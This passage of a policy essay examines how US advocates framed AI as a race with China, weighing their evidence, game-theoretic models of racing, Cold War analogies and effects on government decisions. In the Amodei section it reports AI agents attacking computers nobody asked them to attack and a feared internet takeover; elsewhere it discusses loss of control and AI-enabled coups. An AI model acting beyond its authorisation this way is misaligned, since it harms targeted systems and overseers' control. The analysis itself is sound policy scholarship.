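On the available evidence, this looks like negligence. Nothing suggests that Helberg disbelieved what he said, so it can't be called a lie. But USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), the transcript of the February 2024 hearing that the technology chapter draws on, shows that he gave an opening statement there. He was therefore in a good position to know how thin the evidence was. If he did notice and spoke anyway, he was reckless rather than negligent.

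The policy analyst Dean Ball, cited by Transformer, thought the Manhattan Project idea read more like a throwaway line to attract attention than a serious proposal. That is a poor excuse, because anyone who exaggerates for attention should expect some listeners to believe the exaggeration.

### Kuiken's assumption

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the AGI programme, gave a different reason for it. In an edited and condensed interview with Axios in February 2025, he recalled telling his colleagues to assume that they could be surprised at any time by how advanced China was. He said they shouldn't rely on the intelligence agencies to tell them that China had got further than anyone thought, so America should act decisively without waiting.

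Kuiken's account suggests that the Commission's recommendation was mainly a precaution. If he had seen secret proof of a Chinese AGI programme, he would hardly have needed to argue from an assumption or warn his colleagues against waiting for intelligence. He was open about the assumption in the interview, but the recommendation itself doesn't tell Congress that it rests on one.

The argument for assuming the worst is good, because intelligence agencies do miss things. In September 1949, the CIA still thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union had already tested one in August. American agencies also failed to foresee India's nuclear tests in 1998. An AGI effort might be harder to spot than a bomb programme, since its most important product could be an algorithm known to a few dozen people.

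Waiting for certainty can also use up the time a government needs to respond. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so a country that learns it is behind may not be able to catch up. If the first country to reach superintelligence could make its lead permanent, falling behind would be irreversible, whereas a government can cancel a programme that proves unnecessary. Military planners often prepare for what a rival could do rather than what it says it wants, because intentions can change quickly.

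Kuiken had told his colleagues to expect a surprise, and DeepSeek released R1 two months after the Commission's report. The release partly supported his warning, although the surprise was about a Chinese company's skill and not about Beijing's aims.

Kuiken said much less about the harm a false alarm could do. When Axios asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, he answered that he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one. He acknowledged "definitely risks along the way" and said people would have to confront them. Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, said he would be more worried if America were "asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead. Both men compared an American AGI with a Chinese one. They also needed to compare a race with no race, because how much evidence they owed depends on that comparison.

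### The missile gap

Lovely compares the AI race with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defence officials warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The missile gap is a good test of worst-case assumptions because historians now know roughly how many missiles there were.

The alarm had some basis. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have about 500 intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s. The columnist Joseph Alsop published even more alarming figures, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his successful 1960 presidential campaign.

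New spy satellites then photographed much more of the Soviet Union than spy planes had. In September 1961, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. According to Obsolete, the Soviets had four of these missiles and the United States had dozens, so the missile gap was in America's favour. The estimate of 500 was more than a hundred times too high.

Lovely describes this as a case in which unsupported claims drove policy while officials buried or ignored contrary intelligence. That is a little too simple, because the intelligence agencies produced some of the frightening estimates themselves. They based them on what Soviet factories might be able to build and had few photographs to check them against. The early alarm was closer to honest error than to lying, though politicians who kept repeating the old figures as the estimates came down have less of an excuse.

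False alarms of this kind can contribute to an arms buildup. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union, which had in fact been behind, had more intercontinental missiles than America by about 1970. Alarm over the missile gap wasn't the only cause. The Soviets were also reacting to their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis, for example. But a government can't simply undo the effects of a false alarm once its rival has responded.

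One historical example can't settle how much weight to give the worst case. Critics of the race cite the missile gap, when US intelligence agencies overestimated the Soviets, but advocates can cite the Soviet bomb of 1949, when the agencies underestimated them. Still, the evidence for the missile gap was better in one respect than the evidence in 2024 for a Chinese race to AGI, because Khrushchev was boasting about his missiles, while Beijing had announced no such race.

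The missile gap also ended because America paid for satellites and believed what they showed. Kuiken was right that the Commission shouldn't just wait for intelligence, but his worry about surprise is a much better reason to improve that intelligence than to ignore it. Lovely made a similar point about the "compute gap" that Chris Lehane of OpenAI had warned of a week earlier. The warning sounded like the old one about missiles, and the Commission itself put America ahead in total computing power.

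Anyone who makes an assumption for safety's sake should also be able to say what evidence would lead them to drop it. Scientists on the original Manhattan Project had good reason to fear a German bomb, but by late 1944 it was fairly clear that Germany wasn't close to having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but nearly everyone else stayed. Kuiken didn't tell Axios what evidence would persuade him that China was not about to surprise America. A year without warning signs would not be enough, because there are usually none in the year before a surprise either.

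Kuiken's case differs from Helberg's because Kuiken presented his assumption as an assumption. He was neither lying nor being reckless about the facts, and it was reasonable to expect to be surprised. But he recommended a very dangerous programme without seriously estimating the harm it would do if the assumption were wrong. That was negligent too, though in his advice rather than in his claims about China.

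## Would calling for a race be justified if the danger were real?

Kuiken recommended a race without seriously weighing the harm it could do, but someone who had weighed it might have given the same advice. If racing was the right policy and its advocates had good reasons to think so, they deserve credit for urging it. An advocate who was right by luck deserves much less, just as a doctor deserves little praise for a guess that happens to cure the patient.

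### The case for racing

The argument for racing has four premises:

1. Superintelligence would give whoever controls it decisive power over everyone else.
2. An authoritarian state with that power would use it to dominate other countries.
3. Somebody will build superintelligence soon, whether or not America does.
4. A clear lead would give the leader time to make the technology safe.

If all four are true, it looks reckless for America to hold back. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* traces the idea of decisive power to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as one large enough "to achieve complete world domination". Advocates of racing rarely use his term, but their argument depends on a similar idea. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that losing is much less frightening if the loser can catch up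 later.

They also separate the claim that racing serves a country's own interests from the claim that it is morally right. An advocate who wants moral credit has to defend the second claim, which means showing that an American victory would be much better for the world. People in India or Brazil would share the dangers of a race without having any say in it.

Dario Amodei made the strongest recent version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that is mostly about slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to slow down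 enough for safety work to keep up, and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei would slow AI development only to a point because of China. As Bauschard summarises the argument, if companies in democracies slow down by more than their lead over projects linked to the CCP, China may pull ahead. Amodei thought those projects would risk the same loss of control that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if they avoided disaster, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei said he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

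*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei therefore asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

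This is a much better argument than the Commission's because it limits America to going only as fast as it must to stay ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a country racing to AGI as one that refuses to slow down and tries to slow its rivals. Amodei is now mostly willing for America to slow down, but he still wants to slow China.

### How big is the lead, and in what?

Bauschard thinks Amodei skips several steps between a Chinese lead in AI and Chinese military domination. To turn a better model into a drone fleet, a country still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and get the drones to the battlefield. A specific gap could be very dangerous, for example if China could launch cyberattacks that America couldn't detect or recover from, but a higher place on a general ranking of models isn't necessarily dangerous.

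Supporters of a race can answer that superintelligence would improve the factories too. Bauschard replies that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh advantages in manufacturing, energy and alliances, it is odd to assume that governments will still control it. He accuses Amodei of warning that AI could escape human control and then treating it as an obedient weapon when discussing China. That is a little unfair, because Amodei also fears that Chinese projects will lose control of their AI. But the objection counts against anyone who worries about a Chinese victory and assumes that the United States would control its own AI.

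It is also unclear how long a slowdown America's lead would allow. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that America has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, which would be long enough for the whole slowdown Amodei wants. Yet when Chan testified in April, the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the best American ones.

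Parrack thinks computing power is the better measure, because as AI takes over research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. This reasoning could fail if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs apart, or if export controls broke down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slowing American companies would also slow China, since the American models that Chinese companies learn from would be less capable. If so, fear of China is a good reason to guard chips and models, but a fairly poor reason to develop AI faster.

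### Would winning make America safe?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. It argues that, on these assumptions, a race could lead to war, loss of control or the end of American democracy.

War could come first. If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, Beijing would have good reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to race without a serious risk of this:

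- China doesn't realise what superintelligence could do, in which case America has no rival to race.
- America keeps its project secret, which is unlikely because of the buildings, electricity and staff it would need.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning, which means that the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety.

The first of these is less hopeless than Rendall and colleagues suggest. Aschenbrenner thought that China had not yet recognised the importance of AGI but would, and a country can sensibly build a lead over a rival it expects to have later, though it would be wise to keep the plan secret. Nuclear weapons may also deter an attack on data centres. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine America or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, and they expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

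They add that America risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were nearing AGI. A lead wide enough to leave time for safety might therefore persuade China that it has to act before it is too late.

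Katzke and Futerman argue that only a very sudden jump in AI's abilities would give one country decisive power, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. A sudden jump would also leave the least time to work out how to control the AI, so the risk of losing control is likely to be greatest when winning is most valuable.

Racers reply that researchers need advanced models to learn how to make them safe. Amodei says that slowing down in 2023 to study these risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to a pause at that time. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Safety tests are also of little use if a company feels unable to stop when they show that a model is too dangerous to release.

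If America won the race and kept control, somebody in America would hold the power. Katzke and Futerman think the company, project leader or security agency in charge would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, which would make a coup far easier. Aschenbrenner wanted the Senate to confirm the project's leaders and allies to take part. Both are sensible precautions, but people with an unbeatable weapon could ignore them. Supporters of a race can still argue that a risk of dictatorship is better than one that already exists. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be preferable as long as America stayed democratic, but they doubt it would.

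Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would get decisive power. A small lead may not be enough, and a rival can steal models or sabotage data centres to keep it from growing. If a lead rarely turns into domination, America has less to gain from winning and less to fear from a Chinese lead.

### When is racing the best reply?

Much of the disagreement is about which game America and China are playing. It could be a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, each country prefers to hold back if the other does. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Each can catch a hare alone, and will go after one if he thinks the others are about to leave.

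The table gives America's payoffs, and China's are the same with the roles swapped. The numbers for the prisoner's dilemma come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and those for the stag hunt from Katzke and Futerman. The ranking of the payoffs matters much more than their exact values.

| America's choice | Prisoner's dilemma, China holds back | Prisoner's dilemma, China races | Stag hunt, China holds back | Stag hunt, China races |
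|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, America does better by racing whatever China does. In the stag hunt, America still does better by racing if China races (1 instead of 0). But if China holds back, America gets 10 by also holding back and only 2 by racing, because even the winner of a race risks war, loss of control and a coup.

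What America should do in a stag hunt therefore depends on q, the probability it assigns to China holding back. Holding back is worth 10q to America on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1. Holding back is better when 10q > q + 1, so q must be more than 1/9, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, America would need to be more than 50% confident that China would hold back.

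Advocates who say that China is racing are telling Washington that q, the probability that China holds back, is close to zero. If this claim is false, it does the most damage when the two countries could have cooperated. In a prisoner's dilemma it makes no difference, since America should race anyway. In a stag hunt it can lead a country to race when it would otherwise have held back, and if China reasons the same way about America, both get a payoff of 1 instead of 10.

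Supporters of a race can fairly ask why anyone should believe that it is a stag hunt, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't prove that it is. After arguing that a race is much more dangerous than its supporters admit, they cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. That is still more than the 0 for letting China win, so racing remains the best reply. This would change only if the dangers made racing alone worse than mutual restraint, or mutual racing worse than letting China win. They concede that racing may be warranted against a rival who is certain to race, and their argument relies partly on America's ability to influence whether China races.

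Katzke and Futerman also give an example that favors racing. Suppose America thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will, with results America considers just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will build it. But if talks or inspections brought the 20% down to 5%, as they might, that government should hold back. The example also treats human extinction and Chinese domination as equally bad, a view that a government may hold but others need not share.

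Even countries in a stag hunt need to be able to check on each other. Katzke and Futerman think such checks are feasible because the largest data centres are easy to see, and inspectors would not need to be perfect if both sides badly wanted to avoid a race. They admit checking would get harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips.

Beijing's recent behaviour is mixed evidence on whether China is determined to race. China's foreign ministry called Amodei's warning "fearmongering", according to Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Yet in November Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is far less than a treaty, but China would have little use for a hotline if it were determined to race regardless of the consequences.

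### What a lead does in "Racing to the Precipice"

"Racing to the Precipice", a 2016 journal article by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its level of safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

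The main result of "Racing to the Precipice" is that the danger tends to grow with more teams and more hostility between them. More surprisingly, it also grows when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how much safety it has to give up to win, so it has more reason to gamble than a team that doesn't know where it stands.

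The model partly supports the case for racing, because a larger lead allows the leader to be safer, as Aschenbrenner said. Let e stand for enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind a rival winning safely and 1 if it considers that as bad as a disaster. When two teams know each other's abilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Doubling the lead reduces that chance to 60%.

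But the leader could do better by reducing enmity. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.4 and the lead stays at 0.2, the chance of disaster falls to 50%. Someone who tells both countries that defeat would end freedom pushes enmity towards 1, and might cancel the benefit of the longer lead they are calling for. Real governments can also do things that the teams in this model can't, such as agree on limits and inspect each other. The result about information is therefore a reason to be careful about publicising who is ahead, but not an objection to inspections.

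### The bomb

The atomic bomb is the best historical test of the case for racing, because its early advocates had good reason to fear their rival. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and by the time President Roosevelt received Einstein and Szilard's letter in October 1939, Germany had a uranium project and was at war.

In their 1939 letter, Einstein and Szilard told Roosevelt that a bomb was conceivable but not certain. They asked for regular contact between the government and physicists, money for experiments and a supply of uranium, which was about as much as their evidence could support. The American crash programme came only in 1942, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible.

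Albert Einstein and the other scientists who warned President Roosevelt in 1939 about a German atomic bomb were wrong about how close Germany would get to building one. By 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb was unlikely to help in the war, and the work continued on a small scale. Einstein told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. In 1954 he told the chemist Linus Pauling that he regretted signing the letter to Roosevelt, but that the danger of a German bomb gave some justification for it. If duties depend on the evidence available at the time, he was too hard on himself.

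Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project is a better guide to what advocates are obliged to do once the danger has passed. He had joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using one, and with no German bomb to deter, he had no reason to stay. By his later account, some colleagues stayed after that original reason was gone because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and others because it might save American lives in the war against Japan.

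The race against Germany also helped start one with the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on fission, guessed why, and urged Stalin to build a bomb. Soviet spies then stole much of the design, and America's monopoly lasted four years. In 1946, during that monopoly, America offered to give up its bombs under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. Aschenbrenner also wanted America to win first and offer terms afterwards. He could answer that a handful of atomic bombs was less decisive than superintelligence would be, but the Soviet refusal is still a bad sign for his plan.

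### What an honest advocate could have believed in 2024

A well-informed advocate in 2024 could reasonably have thought that AGI might arrive within a few years, though this was a minority view. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, twenty years after Aschenbrenner's date. But forecasts were quickly moving earlier, and rapid progress since then has made the early dates look much more sensible.

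The advocate could also have believed that superintelligence might give one country decisive power, and that CCP control of it would be terrible. Even if uncertain, these beliefs together supported protecting the labs from spies, restricting chip exports and keeping a lead over China.

A real danger would not have been enough to justify an all-out race. Justifying one also required believing that China would race whatever America did, or that racing was best even if China held back. The public evidence didn't show that the Chinese state was racing. The American government was also already talking to its rival, whereas Roosevelt could hardly have negotiated limits with Hitler in 1939. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and on 16 November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

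An honest advocate might still have judged that talks would fail and that America had to race. Someone who thought the risk of losing control was low could defend that bet, provided they told readers it was a bet, roughly how likely they thought war and loss of control were, and what would change their mind. Aschenbrenner met part of this standard, because he described the danger of a tight race and wanted to use the lead to make AI safer. The Commission published its call for a race three days after Biden and Xi's agreement. It had presumably finished writing by then, but it had known about the Geneva talks for six months, and it didn't explain in its recommendation why America should race instead of building on them.

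## Did race framing change what governments did?

Anyone who blames the advocates for intensifying the race has to show that their advocacy changed what governments did. Race framing almost certainly helped delay an American order on AI safety in 2026, and it probably contributed to the 2022 chip controls. But several other decisions that critics attribute to it have better explanations.

### Following the story through documents

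The most direct attempt to trace these effects is "When the Chips Are Down" (2026), a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim. It describes how the technology industry used the idea of a race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu's history in Transformer, much of which comes from the paper, covers the period from China's 2017 plan to 2026 and draws on advertisements, industry papers, congressional hearings and the careers of officials.

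Liu reports that the race framing stayed much the same while the policies changed. Biden's officials used it to justify cutting off China's supply of chips, and Trump's used it to justify deregulation and selling American technology abroad. Companies with opposite interests used it too. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls so that China would not get ahead, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, said America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world.

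Documents can show who said something first and who had worked with whom, but not what officials would have done otherwise. For example, the Pentagon's annual request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Palantir and Scale AI were urging it to spend more because of China. But AI also became much more capable in those years, and the war in Ukraine gave generals other reasons to want it.

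Officials can also influence companies. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If so, the race story is a very effective lobbying tool, but partly because officials were already worried about China before companies lobbied them.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, gets closer to observing influence. It finds that industry witnesses linked unfettered AI development to protecting American values, and that several senators then took up the link. This is modest evidence, because the senators may already have agreed, and witnesses prepare arguments they expect senators to like.

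### The race as an argument against rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, describes the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. This belief assumes that a lead gained this way will last, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that the extra speed makes the country safer overall. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

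Even if Abiri is right that deregulation is unwise, that does not show that race framing caused it. His evidence that it did is mostly the reasons politicians gave. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said in 2025 that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation", rather than to burden developers with European-style regulation.

Some of Abiri's other examples show that race framing doesn't have to lead to deregulation. Biden said in a farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, and he called for safeguards in the same speech. Many Democrats argue that good rules would help America lead.

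The race argument also fails sometimes. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

### Five decisions

The grades below rate only how strong the evidence is that the decision would have been different if nobody had been telling officials that AI was a race with China.

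| Decision | Evidence that race framing made a difference |
|---|---|
| Chip export controls, October 2022 | Moderate |
| Veto of California's SB 1047, September 2024 | Weak |
| Repeal of Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Weak |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Moderate |
| Postponement of an AI safety order, May 2026 | Strong, for a short delay |

In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Most of the best-known advocates can't have caused this, because Aschenbrenner, Amodei, Wang and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made their calls about two years later. Schmidt and Work's commission is a more plausible cause, since it had recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment in 2021.

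Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the key work on the controls to a few people who had overlapped at a Georgetown University think tank and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked on Schmidt's commission. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says a general worry about AI misuse became a worry about China in 2021 and 2022, including the fear that China might reach AGI first. Three weeks before the controls, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said at a conference held by Schmidt's new think tank that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

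However, Washington might well have restricted these chips without talk of AGI. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) points out that the government restricted individual companies before it imposed broad restrictions. The Commerce Department also gave military reasons, such as China's use of supercomputers in weapons development. And people like Matheny had their influence mainly by joining the government, where they were decision-makers as well as advocates.

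California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed it anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but the main objection in his veto message was that the bill singled out the largest models, whether or not they were being used for something risky. Start-ups, researchers and several Democratic members of Congress had raised other objections. The China argument may have contributed a little to the veto, but no evidence separates its effect from that of the other objections.

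In July 2024, the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal President Biden's AI order, complaining that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks later said that R1 showed Trump had been right, but R1 can't have been the reason for a repeal promised six months earlier. The White House did say that Biden's requirements threatened American technological leadership, but the repeal needs little explanation beyond a new president keeping a promise to undo his predecessor's order.

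In their comments for the Action Plan of July 2025, OpenAI and its competitors were partly repeating the government's own language. Trump had set the goal to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in January, two months before the companies sent in their comments. According to Abiri's notes, Google quoted that phrase approvingly and Anthropic endorsed the effort to strengthen American dominance.

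They may have had more effect on the plan's contents. OpenAI had asked for faster building of infrastructure, more government use of AI and protection from state laws. Trump's officials promised the first two and discouraged state regulation, but they left out copyright, one of OpenAI's main requests, and most of the rest was already popular with Republicans. Michael Kratsios, who signed the introduction, had been a managing director at Scale AI, so that company had little need of a newspaper advertisement to get its views across.

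### The order that Trump didn't sign

The clearest case came on 21 May 2026, when the White House called off a signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to begin. The order Trump was due to sign would have set up a voluntary system for the government to examine the most powerful models before their release. Binkley (2026) reported in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* that Trump explained the decision by saying "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

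This is unusually good evidence, because the person who made the decision cited the race as the reason that same day. Press reports also identify who was urging that view. According to Lawfare, an official said that Sacks, who had left the White House in March, called Trump that morning "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) notes that Sacks sees the race with China as potentially existential.

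Other parts of the story are less certain. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. But Musk and Meta, Zuckerberg's company, say in The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026) that the conversations took place only after Trump had decided. Some of Nextgov's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony. That might explain a change of date, but not why Trump criticised the order itself.

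Sacks also opposes AI regulation because it might hurt American business, so he may have cited China simply because that argument was the most likely to persuade Trump, but it still persuaded him.

The effect didn't last long. Trump signed an order twelve days later, on 2 June. Under it, the government asks companies for up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Opponents may have won changes to the text in the meantime, but they didn't stop the government from asking to see models early.

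By September the argument was working against some of the people who had spread it. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that the heads of leading AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, now supported a coordinated slowdown for safety, but Trump refused, in part because of competition with China. Company heads had spent years telling Washington that it must not fall behind, and they could not easily take that back once a president believed it. Trump might have rejected a slowdown anyway, since he had also dismissed fears about AI as overblown.

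### What became of the Manhattan Project for AGI

The Commission's 2024 proposal for a programme to race to build AGI seems to have had very little direct effect. No known bill would create the programme, and there is no sign that Congress has ever funded it. The closest step Congress has taken, still far short of the proposal, was to order the Pentagon, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, to set up a committee to study the future of AI, including AGI.

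The Genesis Mission looks more like it grew out of the Commission's report. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, a year after the report, and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order also says that America is in a race for global technology dominance. But its goal is to help scientists use AI to make discoveries in fields like nuclear fusion and new materials, not to build AGI. It directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data for this purpose, and provided no new money by itself.

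The Genesis Mission also has a closer predecessor than the Commission's proposal. In July 2024, four months before the Commission reported, the Department of Energy proposed a programme to use its laboratories' computers and data for AI, and two senators introduced a bill to fund it. At most, the Commission helped make the comparison with the Manhattan Project more familiar. Even if the Commission was negligent, its negligence did not produce the programme it asked for.

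### Does race talk change people's minds?

An experiment can test the effect of race framing much more cleanly than documents can. The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. One group read that America should invest more in AI to stay ahead of China, another read about the dangers of an arms race, a third read an appeal to common humanity, and a fourth, for comparison, read none of these. All four groups then said whether America should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race.

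The message about staying ahead made little difference. Only the warning about an arms race had a clear effect, reducing support for investment in military AI. This is some evidence against critics' view that race talk easily stirs up the public. But one short paragraph is weak exposure compared with years of headlines, and many respondents had probably heard the message before.

Newer research doesn't fill the gap. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries and included an experiment on which kinds of AI rules they prefer, but it did not test the effect of messages about an AI race. Support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Years of talk about an AI race have therefore not turned most Americans against regulating AI.

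No published experiment seems to have tested race framing on officials, whose opinions matter much more here. The postponed order suggests that an advocate may need to persuade only one person.

### Effects in China

The best-known report of an effect in China is an anecdote. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025, just as Trump's officials published the Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening claim about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

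The remark is plausible, and it describes the mechanism that critics fear, in which American hawks weaken the people in Beijing who would prefer caution. But it is a single comment by an unnamed Chinese participant, who had an obvious reason to tell an American that the problem was America's fault. Beijing's public response that week was also fairly conciliatory. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI.

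Abiri finds that China similarly sacrificed regulation. In July 2023, regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, though they kept their political censorship and security assessments. Abiri admits that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements. ChatGPT's success the previous winter could explain the change even without American rhetoric, since a government that sees a foreign product succeed will want its own companies to catch up. Xi Jinping was also telling officials as early as 2018 to occupy the high ground in AI.

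The effect of American chip controls is much better documented. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* finds that the controls raised the cost and uncertainty of developing AI in China, and that Chinese companies responded with models that need less computing power. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, which Nvidia had made less powerful so it could legally sell them in China.

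Liu and Widder compared how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries wrote about DeepSeek. American officials treated its R1 model as evidence that the export controls were leaking and needed tightening. The state news agency Xinhua presented it as proof that the controls had failed and that sanctions only push Chinese companies to innovate. Each side took R1 as a reason to carry on, much as the security dilemma predicts. The comparison shows how people interpreted the model, but not whether either government changed its plans as a result.

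The strongest evidence that American race framing changed Chinese behaviour concerns chips. Schmidt's commission probably contributed to the 2022 controls, which sped up China's effort to make its own chips, though Beijing already had that goal.

### Selling chips and holding talks

The American government has more than once allowed the sale of the most important equipment to China, which it would be unlikely to do if race framing controlled its policy. Phenomenal World (2025) describes a shift in Washington from guarding American chips to exporting American technology worldwide. In July 2025, the month of the Action Plan, the government let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. It later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take the H200 decision as a sign that America has not consistently been racing.

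Sacks could reply that the sales were part of the race, because Chinese companies that depend on American chips have less reason to buy Chinese ones. That strategy is coherent, but if the race can justify both withholding chips and selling them, officials' belief in a race doesn't tell us which they will do. Something else, such as Nvidia's interests or Trump's wish for a trade deal, has to explain the choice. This fits Edelman's view, in the Brookings discussion, that the race is mostly a rationalisation after the fact.

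The two governments also kept talking. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two presidents agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord among six American technology companies, as The Star (2026) reported in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*.

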